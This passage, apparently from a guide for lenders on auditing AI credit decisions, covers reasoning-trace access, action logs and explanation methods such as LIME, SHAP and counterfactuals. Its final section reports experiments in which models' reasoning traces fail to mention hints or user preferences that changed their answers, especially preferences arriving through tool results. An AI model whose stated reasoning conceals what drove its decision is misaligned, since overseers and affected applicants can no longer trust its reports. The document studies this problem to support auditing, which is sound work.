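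His objection is weaker for an auditor than for a casual reader, because an auditor can use software to search thousands of traces for a word such as "church". It also does not make summaries more trustworthy. Someone who has only the summary is reading one model's account of another model's text and cannot check it against the original. Separate experiments have tested whether the original reflects what drove the decision.

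### Fuller access by contract

Anthropic used to disclose more. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. For a while, customers could ask for an exception. In January 2026, AWS's *Extended thinking*, a draft guide for its European cloud, referred customers who wanted the full output of Claude 4 models to their account team. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* referred customers who needed it "in rare cases" to the sales team.

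The offer is missing from Anthropic's November documentation and from AWS's newer guide. AWS's guide also describes a restriction on the comments Claude Fable 5 sometimes makes between tool calls, such as which file it will check next. Customers now receive these comments as summaries or, by default, as empty blocks, and cannot opt out. Private agreements for fuller access may still exist, so a large bank should ask, though a small lender that buys through a software firm has little bargaining power.

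Even the US government may struggle to get more. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, drafted a clause on AI. It would have required contractors to supply a summary of all intermediate steps between input and output, the methods used to retrieve data, and the rationale for decisions, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). GSA (2026) published a revised draft for comment in June, which is not yet in force. The revision exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the revision would also bind companies further down the supply chain, including model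 developers that never signed the government's contract.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of government contractors, objected in August that several of the requirements assume a contractor owns and runs the model, when most contractors only use or build on someone else's. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that firms building on other companies' models cannot make the provider disclose the intermediate steps that the clause requires, and that even audit logging depends partly on the provider. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a provider refuses to cooperate. The association has an interest in lighter duties, but the vendors' documentation supports it on this point, since a contractor whose product runs on Claude does not receive the trace it would have to hand over.

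The same is true of the firm that sold the lender its system. If its brochure promises "full transparency of reasoning", the manager should ask which company's model the product uses and check the promise against that company's documentation before she signs.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The operator can save every raw trace and record the network's internal activity while it processes a file. OpenAI lets operators of its open-weight gpt-oss models see the raw chain of thought, but withholds it from users of its hosted models.

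The operator does work that a vendor would otherwise do. A gpt-oss model writes its reasoning to one channel and its answer to another, and OpenAI advises developers to drop old reasoning from the conversation once the model has answered. A lender that follows this advice without first saving a copy loses the reasoning it chose the model for as evidence. The lender also has to filter the reasoning before any applicant sees it, and protect it because it will repeat details of people's finances.

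Staff are probably the largest obstacle. The lender needs engineers to install, secure and update the model, and powerful hardware to run it. Reading traces takes time but no special training. Interpreting a recording of internal activity takes research skills that few lenders have on staff, so most can't use this advantage in practice. A lender can avoid some of this work by paying another company to run an open-weight model for it. OpenAI asks companies that offer gpt-oss in this way to follow a convention of returning the raw trace unless the customer declines it. The lender would then get the traces, but probably not the internal activity.

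Choosing a more transparent model also means giving up some capability. In 2025 VentureBeat described the choice as one between top-performing opaque models and more transparent ones. This is still broadly true, although the best open-weight models are now only some months behind. A loan file with a dozen figures and a written policy may not need the strongest model. The lender can find out by running both kinds on a few hundred past applications and comparing the errors. An open-weight model's trace can't explain what a hosted model decided, because the trace is evidence only about the model that produced it.

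Some buyers may have fewer models to choose from. GSA's March draft would have barred contractors from using foreign AI, including foreign open-source components, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. VentureBeat's two examples of open alternatives, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are Chinese.

### Action logs

The most dependable record of an agent's work is one the lender makes itself. To use a tool that the lender provides, such as a credit search, Claude returns the tool's name and inputs. The lender's software runs the search and sends back the result, so it can save both the request and the result without relying on a summary. Google's service likewise lists the user's inputs, the model's tool calls and its outputs in the order they occurred.

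A log omits any step the model does in its hidden reasoning. If the model works out the debt ratio there, the log shows the decision but not the calculation. The lender can design the system to prevent this, for example by requiring the agent to use a calculator tool for every ratio and to retrieve the relevant policy rule before it decides. Some recent Claude models also write progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. These notes are a poor substitute for log entries because the customer receives only a summary of each one, and the model sometimes leaves notes out, more often in long tasks.

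The log should name the exact model version, since vendors replace their models often. AWS publishes details of each model. Its document *Claude Opus 5*, for example, lists a launch date of 24 July 2026, a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and the status "active". Once a vendor retires a version, the lender can no longer rerun old cases on it.

Reasoning settings are easy to record wrongly. OpenAI lets customers change the amount of reasoning in the middle of a conversation, but the response still reports the original setting, so the lender has to log the change itself. If a customer switches Claude's reasoning on or off partway through a task, Anthropic's service turns reasoning off for that request without an error message. OpenAI's responses can report that the service has dropped earlier reasoning, and why. Those reports are also worth saving, because they show when an agent did the rest of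 its work on a file without its earlier reasoning.

Testers used to make repeated runs more alike by lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. That option has largely gone, since Anthropic's newer models reject any value except the default. The manager therefore has to rerun the loan application enough times to see how often the model refuses.

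The contract should also settle who owns the log. GSA's draft counts logs among the outputs the government would own. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wants contractors to keep security logs and usage data that contain no government information. A private lender has no ownership clause unless it negotiates one, and may discover during a lawsuit that its vendor holds the records.

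### Questions a log can answer

The manager can answer these questions from a good log, without a reasoning trace.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the agent use the right documents? | The inputs, and the files its tools retrieved |
| Did it work from correct figures? | The numbers it sent to each tool, compared with the documents |
| Did it have the current lending policy? | The instructions and policy text it received that day |
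| Did it look up anything it should not have? | The full list of tool calls |
| Did a person review the case, and what did they change? | The lender's own record of the review, with times |
| Can the lender rerun the case? | The saved inputs, model version and settings |

In a variant of the loan case, the applicant's debts come to £1,500 a month, including £300 for a car. The agent finds the car payment in both the credit record and a bank statement, counts it twice, and sends a total of £1,800 to the calculator. On a monthly income of £4,000, the ratio is then 45% instead of 37.5%, and the lender refuses a loan that its policy allows. The log contains the credit record, the bank statement and the £1,800, so a clerk could find the mistake in minutes. A summary that reported a ratio above the limit would repeat the mistake without revealing it.

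It is harder to learn whether a piece of information influenced a decision. If a bank statement in the file lists donations to a mosque, the log shows that the model received them but not whether they affected the refusal. To find that out, the manager has to rerun the saved file without the donations.

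## Explanation methods applied after a decision, and their proven limits

The best-known methods for explaining a decision automate the kind of rerun that left out the mosque donations. They send the model many altered versions of a case and condense its answers into a few numbers or a sentence. A lender can apply them to software it bought, because they require little more than permission to run the model. They work better on scoring models, whose inputs have names such as income and debt, than on language models, whose input is a long text.

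### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which explains a single decision by any model. A short enough piece of a curve looks straight. Similarly, a complicated model may behave almost like a weighted sum for applications that closely resemble each other.

To explain the refused loan, the software makes several thousand copies of the application and alters some entries in each. The lender's model scores every copy. The software looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces those scores as well as possible. Errors on copies that closely resemble the real application count most. The explanation is the list of weights. A negative weight on the debt ratio, for example, would mean that a higher ratio lowers the score for applicants like this one.

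LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the lender's model, and π weights each altered copy by how close it is to the original. L is the weighted error in g's approximation of f. Ω penalises complexity, such as the number of features g uses, to keep the explanation short enough to read.

LIME can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons, which its accuracy alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished forum posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

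If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the software can estimate how well the sum fits and show the user that estimate. A manager who receives a LIME explanation should ask for it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) warns that two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations even when the model's prediction is the same, so she should also be wary of comparing explanations between applicants.

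### SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants according to what each adds. In SHAP, the participants are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score, such as the average for all applicants.

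What a feature adds can depend on which other features the model already has. SHAP therefore gives each feature "its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features", in the words of Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
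|---|---|
| φᵢ | The attribution to feature i, in points of score |
| n | The number of features |
| S | A set of features that does not include i |
| s | The number of features in S |
| Σ | Add up the results for every possible S, including the empty set |
| ! | Factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is 1 |
| S ∪ {i} | The set S with feature i added |
| v(S) | The score to expect when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the baseline group |

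The second bracket is what feature i adds once the model has the features in S. The first bracket is the weight given to that case. It equals the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are revealed to the model one at a time in random order.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per feature, only the Shapley value formula has all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. A missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall.

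The proof does not specify a baseline, and v(S) is hard to calculate exactly. A common shortcut for estimating it treats the features as unrelated. The software may then use the model to score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job, and those scores affect the explanation given for a real applicant.

### One refusal, two baselines

Suppose a lender scores applicants using the formula 2 × income + 0.5 × tenure, where income is in tens of thousands of pounds a year and tenure is the number of years in the present job. An applicant needs 13 points to pass. One applicant earns £30,000 a year and has been in her job for 10 years. She scores 6 + 5 = 11, so the lender refuses her.

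The table shows her attributions against two baselines, the average applicant (income 4, tenure 6) and the average approved applicant (income 5, tenure 12).

| Features set to the applicant's own values | Score, average applicant as baseline | Score, average approved applicant as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 16 |
| Income only | 9 | 12 |
| Tenure only | 13 | 15 |
| Both | 11 | 11 |
| **Attribution to income** | **−2** | **−4** |
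| **Attribution to tenure** | **+2** | **−1** |

With two features, each can come first or second, and each order counts for half. Relative to the average applicant, income moves the score from 11 to 9 if it comes first and from 13 to 11 if it comes after tenure. Both changes are −2, so income's attribution is −2. The changes match because this model is a weighted sum, for which the formula reduces to the weight times the difference from the average. This gives 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 for income and 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 for tenure.

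When the baseline changes to approved applicants, the applicant's tenure changes from a strength to a weakness, even though the model and her file are the same. The lender could truthfully tell her that her tenure counted for or against her, depending on the comparison group. If she received only one of these explanations, she could not tell that the other was available.

The average applicant is also a strange baseline for explaining a refusal. The attributions add up to zero because her score equals the average applicant's, which would also fail. The calculation doesn't use the pass mark of 13. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to unstated choices like this one. The method described earlier from the American commentary on credit refusals avoids the problem by specifying the comparison group as people who scored at or just above the pass mark.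 Lenders elsewhere should state their comparison group in the refusal letter.

In the original loan case, SHAP has a different problem. The applicant fails two tests, one on debt ratio and one on time in the job, and either failure is enough for a refusal. Let approval be 1 and refusal 0, and let the baseline be someone who passes both tests. Whichever fact the model gets first lowers the result from 1 to 0, and the other then changes nothing. SHAP averages over the two orders, so each fact gets −½. An applicant could easily conclude that paying off a debt would get her halfway to a loan, when it would change nothing unless she also stayed longer in her job.

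Attributions that give each feature a single score cannot show that two features must both change to alter a decision. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such attributions cannot represent even some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have changed the outcome. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that they would have got it with £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led the model to return score p, and the other values that would have led it to return p′ with everything else unchanged. An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible.

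Such statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They also leave out the model's inner workings, which protects trade secrets and spares the reader the mathematics. The EU's top court said this kind of account could satisfy the right to an explanation in credit profiling.

The small lender's applicant is 2 points short. An extra £10,000 a year in income (1 unit) would bring her to 13, and so would four more years in her job. These counterfactuals are built around the pass mark, which the attributions left out, and they need no baseline. A counterfactual can also show that two facts must both change, as in the original loan case.

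Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals when several are possible, since the smallest change is not always the most useful and some facts are beyond a person's control. An applicant cannot gain four years of tenure in a month, for example. A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant gets her extra £10,000 by moving to another employer, her tenure drops to zero and her score falls from 11 to 8, so a statement that was true of the formula was bad career advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such linked changes together, which requires the lender to know which facts tend to change together.

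The applicant and the manager both learn from the two counterfactuals which changes would get her approved and how large they must be. The manager can confirm this by entering the new values and running the model. Neither learns why a year in the job should be worth half a point, whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, or whether her file is correct.

A counterfactual explanation can leave a mistake in the applicant's file unnoticed, even though such mistakes are often easy to correct. Suppose the applicant has been in her job for 14 years and a clerk typed 10. She will probably notice if the letter mentions tenure, but she won't if it says only that £10,000 more income would have been enough. The refusal will then stand, although she was entitled to the 13 points. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise calls counterfactuals an inefficient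 tool for finding errors in data or computation. A lender can largely solve this problem by also sending the applicant the values it used.

### Disagreement between methods

A manager who applies two explanation methods to the same refusal may get two different lists of reasons. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. It calls for evaluation measures that would help users tell which explanation is more reliable.

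*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular datasets, some of them synthetic, and found that none was best on all of them. It argues that developers should show users how accurate a method has been on the kind of data being used, instead of choosing it by reputation.

Changing the model also changes the explanation, even when the new model is about as accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP values from accurate tree-based models, linear models and neural networks, and found that the values differed by model type for the same decisions. It ruled out random variation in training as the cause. The models may use the data differently, so the disagreement does not make SHAP wrong. However, a SHAP value describes only one vendor's model, and a lender should not present it as a fact about what makes borrowers risky.

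People often read attributions as evidence of what a model has learned. A standard example, retold by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared in many of the horse pictures. An attribution map had highlighted the watermark. *Feature salience* (2026) disputes the inference. It found that these explanations are driven by how conspicuous a feature is, not how informative it is for the task, so a map might highlight a watermark whether or not the watermark helped to identify horses.

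In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define what makes an explanation correct before they rely on one. One criterion in this work is that a method should give weight only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome, but a good model can also use features that are not. Suppose a lender records all deposits into an applicant's account and, separately, transfers from relatives. The transfers may not be associated with repayment on their own, but a good model would subtract them from the deposits to find the applicant's salary. An attribution method would then correctly show that transfers lowered the score, and a reader would wrongly conclude that people whose families help them are bad risks.

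Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The −2 and +2 for the small lender's applicant do not contradict the −4 and −1. But a lender with several defensible explanations can pick the most convenient one. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) warns that attributions can look plausible even when the model is unreliable or biased, so people can use them to justify decisions that nobody has properly checked. A lender gives an auditor less reason for suspicion if it chooses and records its method and baseline before the first complaint arrives.

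### The impossibility theorem for attribution

Better software can't remove all of these difficulties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing when used to predict how a model responds to a change. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

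A model with one feature can show the problem. Suppose the baseline is a single person who earns £50,000 and scores 8, while the applicant earns £30,000 and scores 6. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 6 − 8 = −2, however the score varies between those incomes. In one model, the score rises steadily from 6 to 8, so a raise to £35,000 brings the applicant to 6.5. In another, the score first falls to 5 at £35,000 and then climbs to 8. The applicant sees −2 in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether the raise would help or hurt her score.

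The theorem applies to any rule that uses only an attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near the case, such as whether more income raises the score. The rule has one worst-case rate of correct answers for models with that behaviour and another for models with the contrary behaviour, and the two rates can never add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin instead gives 50% for each, which already adds up to 100%.

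The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that the baseline includes some values outside that neighbourhood. This is nearly always true of income. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to vary freely outside the neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks meet this assumption. Weighted sums don't, so the theorem does not apply to the small lender's formula, and a reader who knows the baseline can correctly infer direction from SHAP there. Models built from decision trees change in steps, so they don't strictly meet the assumption, but they can take almost any shape away from the case, and the same trick probably works on them.

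Bilodeau and colleagues also examined whether attributions fail outside the worst case, because a real lender's model is trained on data from real borrowers and its score may never dip at £35,000. For a family of very simple curved models, chosen at random, they proved that under certain conditions on the baseline the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of the effect between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions could predict how the output responded to moderate changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that use only the case's surroundings did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

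The networks were small, and these findings don't rule out a good result on one lender's model. But the lender needs a reason to expect one. It could require its vendor to build a model in which a higher income can never lower the score, which would answer the question about direction without any attribution. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also gives a clue, since it suggests that explanations tend to carry information about a model where they vary only slightly across the region around a case.

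Running the model many times avoids the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user who tries enough altered inputs can detect whether a feature matters, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A scoring model can do that quickly, while a language model would take far longer and cost more. But a manager who only wants to know the effect of a £5,000 raise can enter the new income and look at the result.

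### Evidence that a decision was wrong

An applicant who contests a refusal has to give the lender a reason to reverse it, and a description of the model is not enough. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examined whether standard explanations can supply such a reason. They judged refusals by the lender's own standards and set aside disputes about its values. A refusal is wrong in the strongest sense if the applicant would have repaid. It is wrong in a weaker sense if people with her true income, debts and tenure repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold, but the system refused her because the model or the data was faulty.

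The usual argument for explanations is that people can compare them with common sense, but this comparison can reveal a mistake without showing which decision was wrong. For example, a rejected loan applicant may learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with £10 more income a year. She may reasonably object that £10 can't matter and that the lender should treat two such similar people alike. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the person with £10 more rather than rejecting her.

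Freiesleben and colleagues proved a similar result for LIME. In their example, LIME's output implies that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. If a larger request should lower the chance, as common sense suggests, and LIME fits the model well enough, then the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar applications. But its estimate for this applicant may be accurate, or off by too little to change the decision. They proved a related limit for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. Most models make some mistakes, so knowing that there is one among similar cases is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong.

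The theorems do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a footnote that one version of it depends too heavily on the model's predictions for people far from the applicant to reliably detect even nearby errors. They expect the conclusion to hold for explanation methods in general, but have not proved it.

They describe other evidence that would justify a reversal. An applicant can show that the lender used wrong data and that the model approves her with the right data, as it would approve the woman whose 14 years in the job were recorded as 10. For this, she needs to see the values the lender used and try a limited number of alternatives on the model. She can also present something the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. No software can determine how much that should count, so she has to persuade a person.

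Disagreement among equally good models is a less obvious kind of evidence. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process, and other choices would have produced a different model with about the same accuracy. Suppose the vendor trains 100 such models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the estimated chance that a model trained this way decides her case wrongly is at least 30%. This estimate assumes that her data is correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it uses.

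Freiesleben and colleagues concede that providing all this would be a burden, because the vendor would have to train and check many models, and letting applicants try out alternatives could reveal commercial secrets. They reply that the right to contest a decision may otherwise be meaningless, and that a lender that can't support it should perhaps not automate the decision. They add that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to such evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the EU standard as an account of how the person's data led to the result, detailed enough to check and contest it. A counterfactual may therefore satisfy a court as an explanation while leaving the applicant with little to use in an appeal. Showing applicants their data and letting them try corrected values is the cheapest of these measures for a lender that bought its software,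 and it needs no new models.

The result is about wrong predictions and does not rule out using explanations in disputes about discrimination. If the model refuses an application but approves it once the sentence about religion is removed, the applicant does not have to prove that she would have repaid. The counterfactual shows that the decision depended on something the lender had no right to use.

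### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that organisations should use models people can follow from the start instead of adding explanations to models nobody can follow. The small lender's manager, for example, can print her formula on a card, recalculate any score by hand, and show the applicant where each point came from. She doesn't need LIME or SHAP, so she can't choose a flattering baseline. An applicant who disputes the half point for each year of tenure is disputing the rule that decided her case. Someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation of the model, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* points out.

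Rudin later proposed a rule that nobody may use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would nearly end the use of opaque models for these decisions.

A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that no reader can follow a weighted sum of a thousand features. An interpretable model can also be unfair. Amsterdam built one to select welfare applications for investigation and still found bias in it.

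The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee assumed this in 2017, at least for large datasets. In credit, tree-based models are more accurate, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* described. Even a small loss of accuracy harms people, because lenders refuse more applicants who would have repaid and lend to more who cannot.

But a particular lender can't infer from an average lead on benchmarks how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler model. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that many different models typically fit the same data equally well, and they mention interpretability as one legitimate reason to choose among them. This supports Rudin's position but does not prove it, because none of the equally good models has to be simple. The lender can measure the loss by fitting a short points table and a tree-based model to its own past loans,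 then comparing how well each predicts repayment on loans not used to fit either. If the difference is a few cases in a thousand, being able to explain and correct every decision is probably worth more. If the difference is large, even Rudin's rule would allow the opaque model.

Accuracy figures can also make an opaque model look better than it is. The forum classifier was 94% accurate because of a quirk in its training data. If the classifier had been a short list of weighted words, anyone could have seen "Posting" near the top of the list before using it.

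### Text and images

The case for interpretable models is weaker when the input is a letter or a photograph. Unlike income, a single pixel has no meaning by itself, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. A table assigning points to each pixel would be unreadable and inaccurate. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, but lenders have no simple model that reads free-form letters as well as current language models do.

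Explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards is also harder when the model works with text. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on a model that classified texts as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients helped identify the words that mattered. But explanations based on attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other, often emphasised words that had no bearing on the sentiment. SHAP's results varied with sampling choices and with how the software represented the text, so similar texts could get different explanations.

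A promising compromise is to have a language model read the material and a simpler model make the decision. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) applies this idea to judging the quality of texts. A language model answers a checklist of specific questions rather than giving an overall verdict, and a separate model for tabular data combines the answers into a result. When that second model consists of decision trees, a version of SHAP can calculate the attributions exactly, without sampling, and each attribution refers to a question a person can understand.

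A lender could go further and have the language model answer questions such as "Does the payslip show a permanent contract?" and "What is the monthly income before tax?", then use a points table to turn the answers into a score. How the model arrived at each answer would remain opaque, but a clerk could check the answer against the payslip, and so could the applicant if the lender sent her the answers.

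## Experiments on models' own accounts of their reasoning

A clerk can check a language model's reading of a payslip, but a lender that lets the model decide on loans has to rely more on the model's account of its decision, either in its reasoning trace or in a later self-report. Researchers usually test such accounts by adding something to the input that is meant to influence the model and checking whether the model mentions it.

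Many researchers already assume in their work that traces are accurate. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. The share was higher in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37 papers) and in medicine (14 of 35). A medical system might, for example, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a CT scan and write a rationale, which its developers then present as how it reached the diagnosis. In law and finance the share was 3 of 13, too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

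### The hint test

One question in the experiments by Li and colleagues asked what a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem was concerned with. The model correctly chose pilgrimages. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor favoured "the reconstruction of trade routes", it switched to that. A hint test collects many such switches and checks how often the trace mentions the professor. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test in four steps:

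1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, which Young picked at random.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the model changed its answer and the new answer is the hinted option.
4. For those cases alone, a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. If 100 of 500 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 of those traces acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40%. The other 400 don't count because the hint did not visibly change them.

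Normally nobody knows what drove a model's answer, but in this test the hint is the only change to the input, so it very probably caused the switch. Some switches may still happen by chance. Young limited these by setting the randomness in the model's choice of words to zero. An office manager could run a similar test on loan files that her system approves, by adding a clerk's note that recommends refusal and reading the traces for the files where the decision changes.

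### Acknowledgment rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

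Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to, but developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a trace reports what influenced the answer.

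Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 exam questions, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion parameters at a time, had a rate of 84.9%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B, which uses 32 billion.

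Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and the share of its influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the influence rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young gives three likely reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the hosted version of the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Such a rate is therefore not a fixed property of a model. Even at the higher rate, about one in four influenced answers came with a trace that did not acknowledge the influence.

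The kind of hint mattered a great deal in Young's results:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's metadata gives this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
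| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

A loan file is more likely to contain influences like the first two, such as a record that the lender refused the same person last year, or a remark by a senior colleague. Models most often acknowledged the hints that suggested cheating. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, found a sharper contrast on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds outside exams and puzzles, traces are least informative about influences that look innocent.

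### What counts as acknowledgment

Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer or only mentioned it. The second searched for telling phrases such as "the professor believes", accepted any trace that contained one, and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The first method gave the overall rate of 69.7%, and the second gave 82.6%.

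For the professor hint, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Presumably most traces mentioned the professor, but many then argued for the answer as if the opinion had made no difference. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B placing seventh of twelve under the first method and top under the second. A manager whose vendor quotes a faithfulness score should therefore ask what the judge counted as an acknowledgment.

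In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an option, so there was little reason to expect a short answer to discuss the hint. Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for customers whose vendor withholds the raw trace, because they may see little more than the final answer.

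### Influences inside retrieved documents

Hint tests normally put the hint next to the question, but an agent that handles loans is more likely to come across an influence in an email or customer record it retrieves with a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. The information was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

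The researchers counted only traces that stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They would not count a trace that noted the user was conservative and then argued for the conservative side as though on the merits.

All 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. To measure the risk for someone who reads the traces, Gema and colleagues calculated how often an answer follows the preference with no such statement in the trace:

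silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces state the intention)

Silent adoption is the share of all answers that follow the preference without the trace stating the intention to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces state that intention, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Silent adoption was higher on every model for information from tools.

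Each question has only two sides, so some answers probably matched the preference by coincidence, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose in the trace. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing conditions than for counting cases of hidden influence. The researchers also wrote the tool call, so the models did not choose to look the information up. The rates also depended on which judge was used, although the overall pattern was the same with a second judge from another company.

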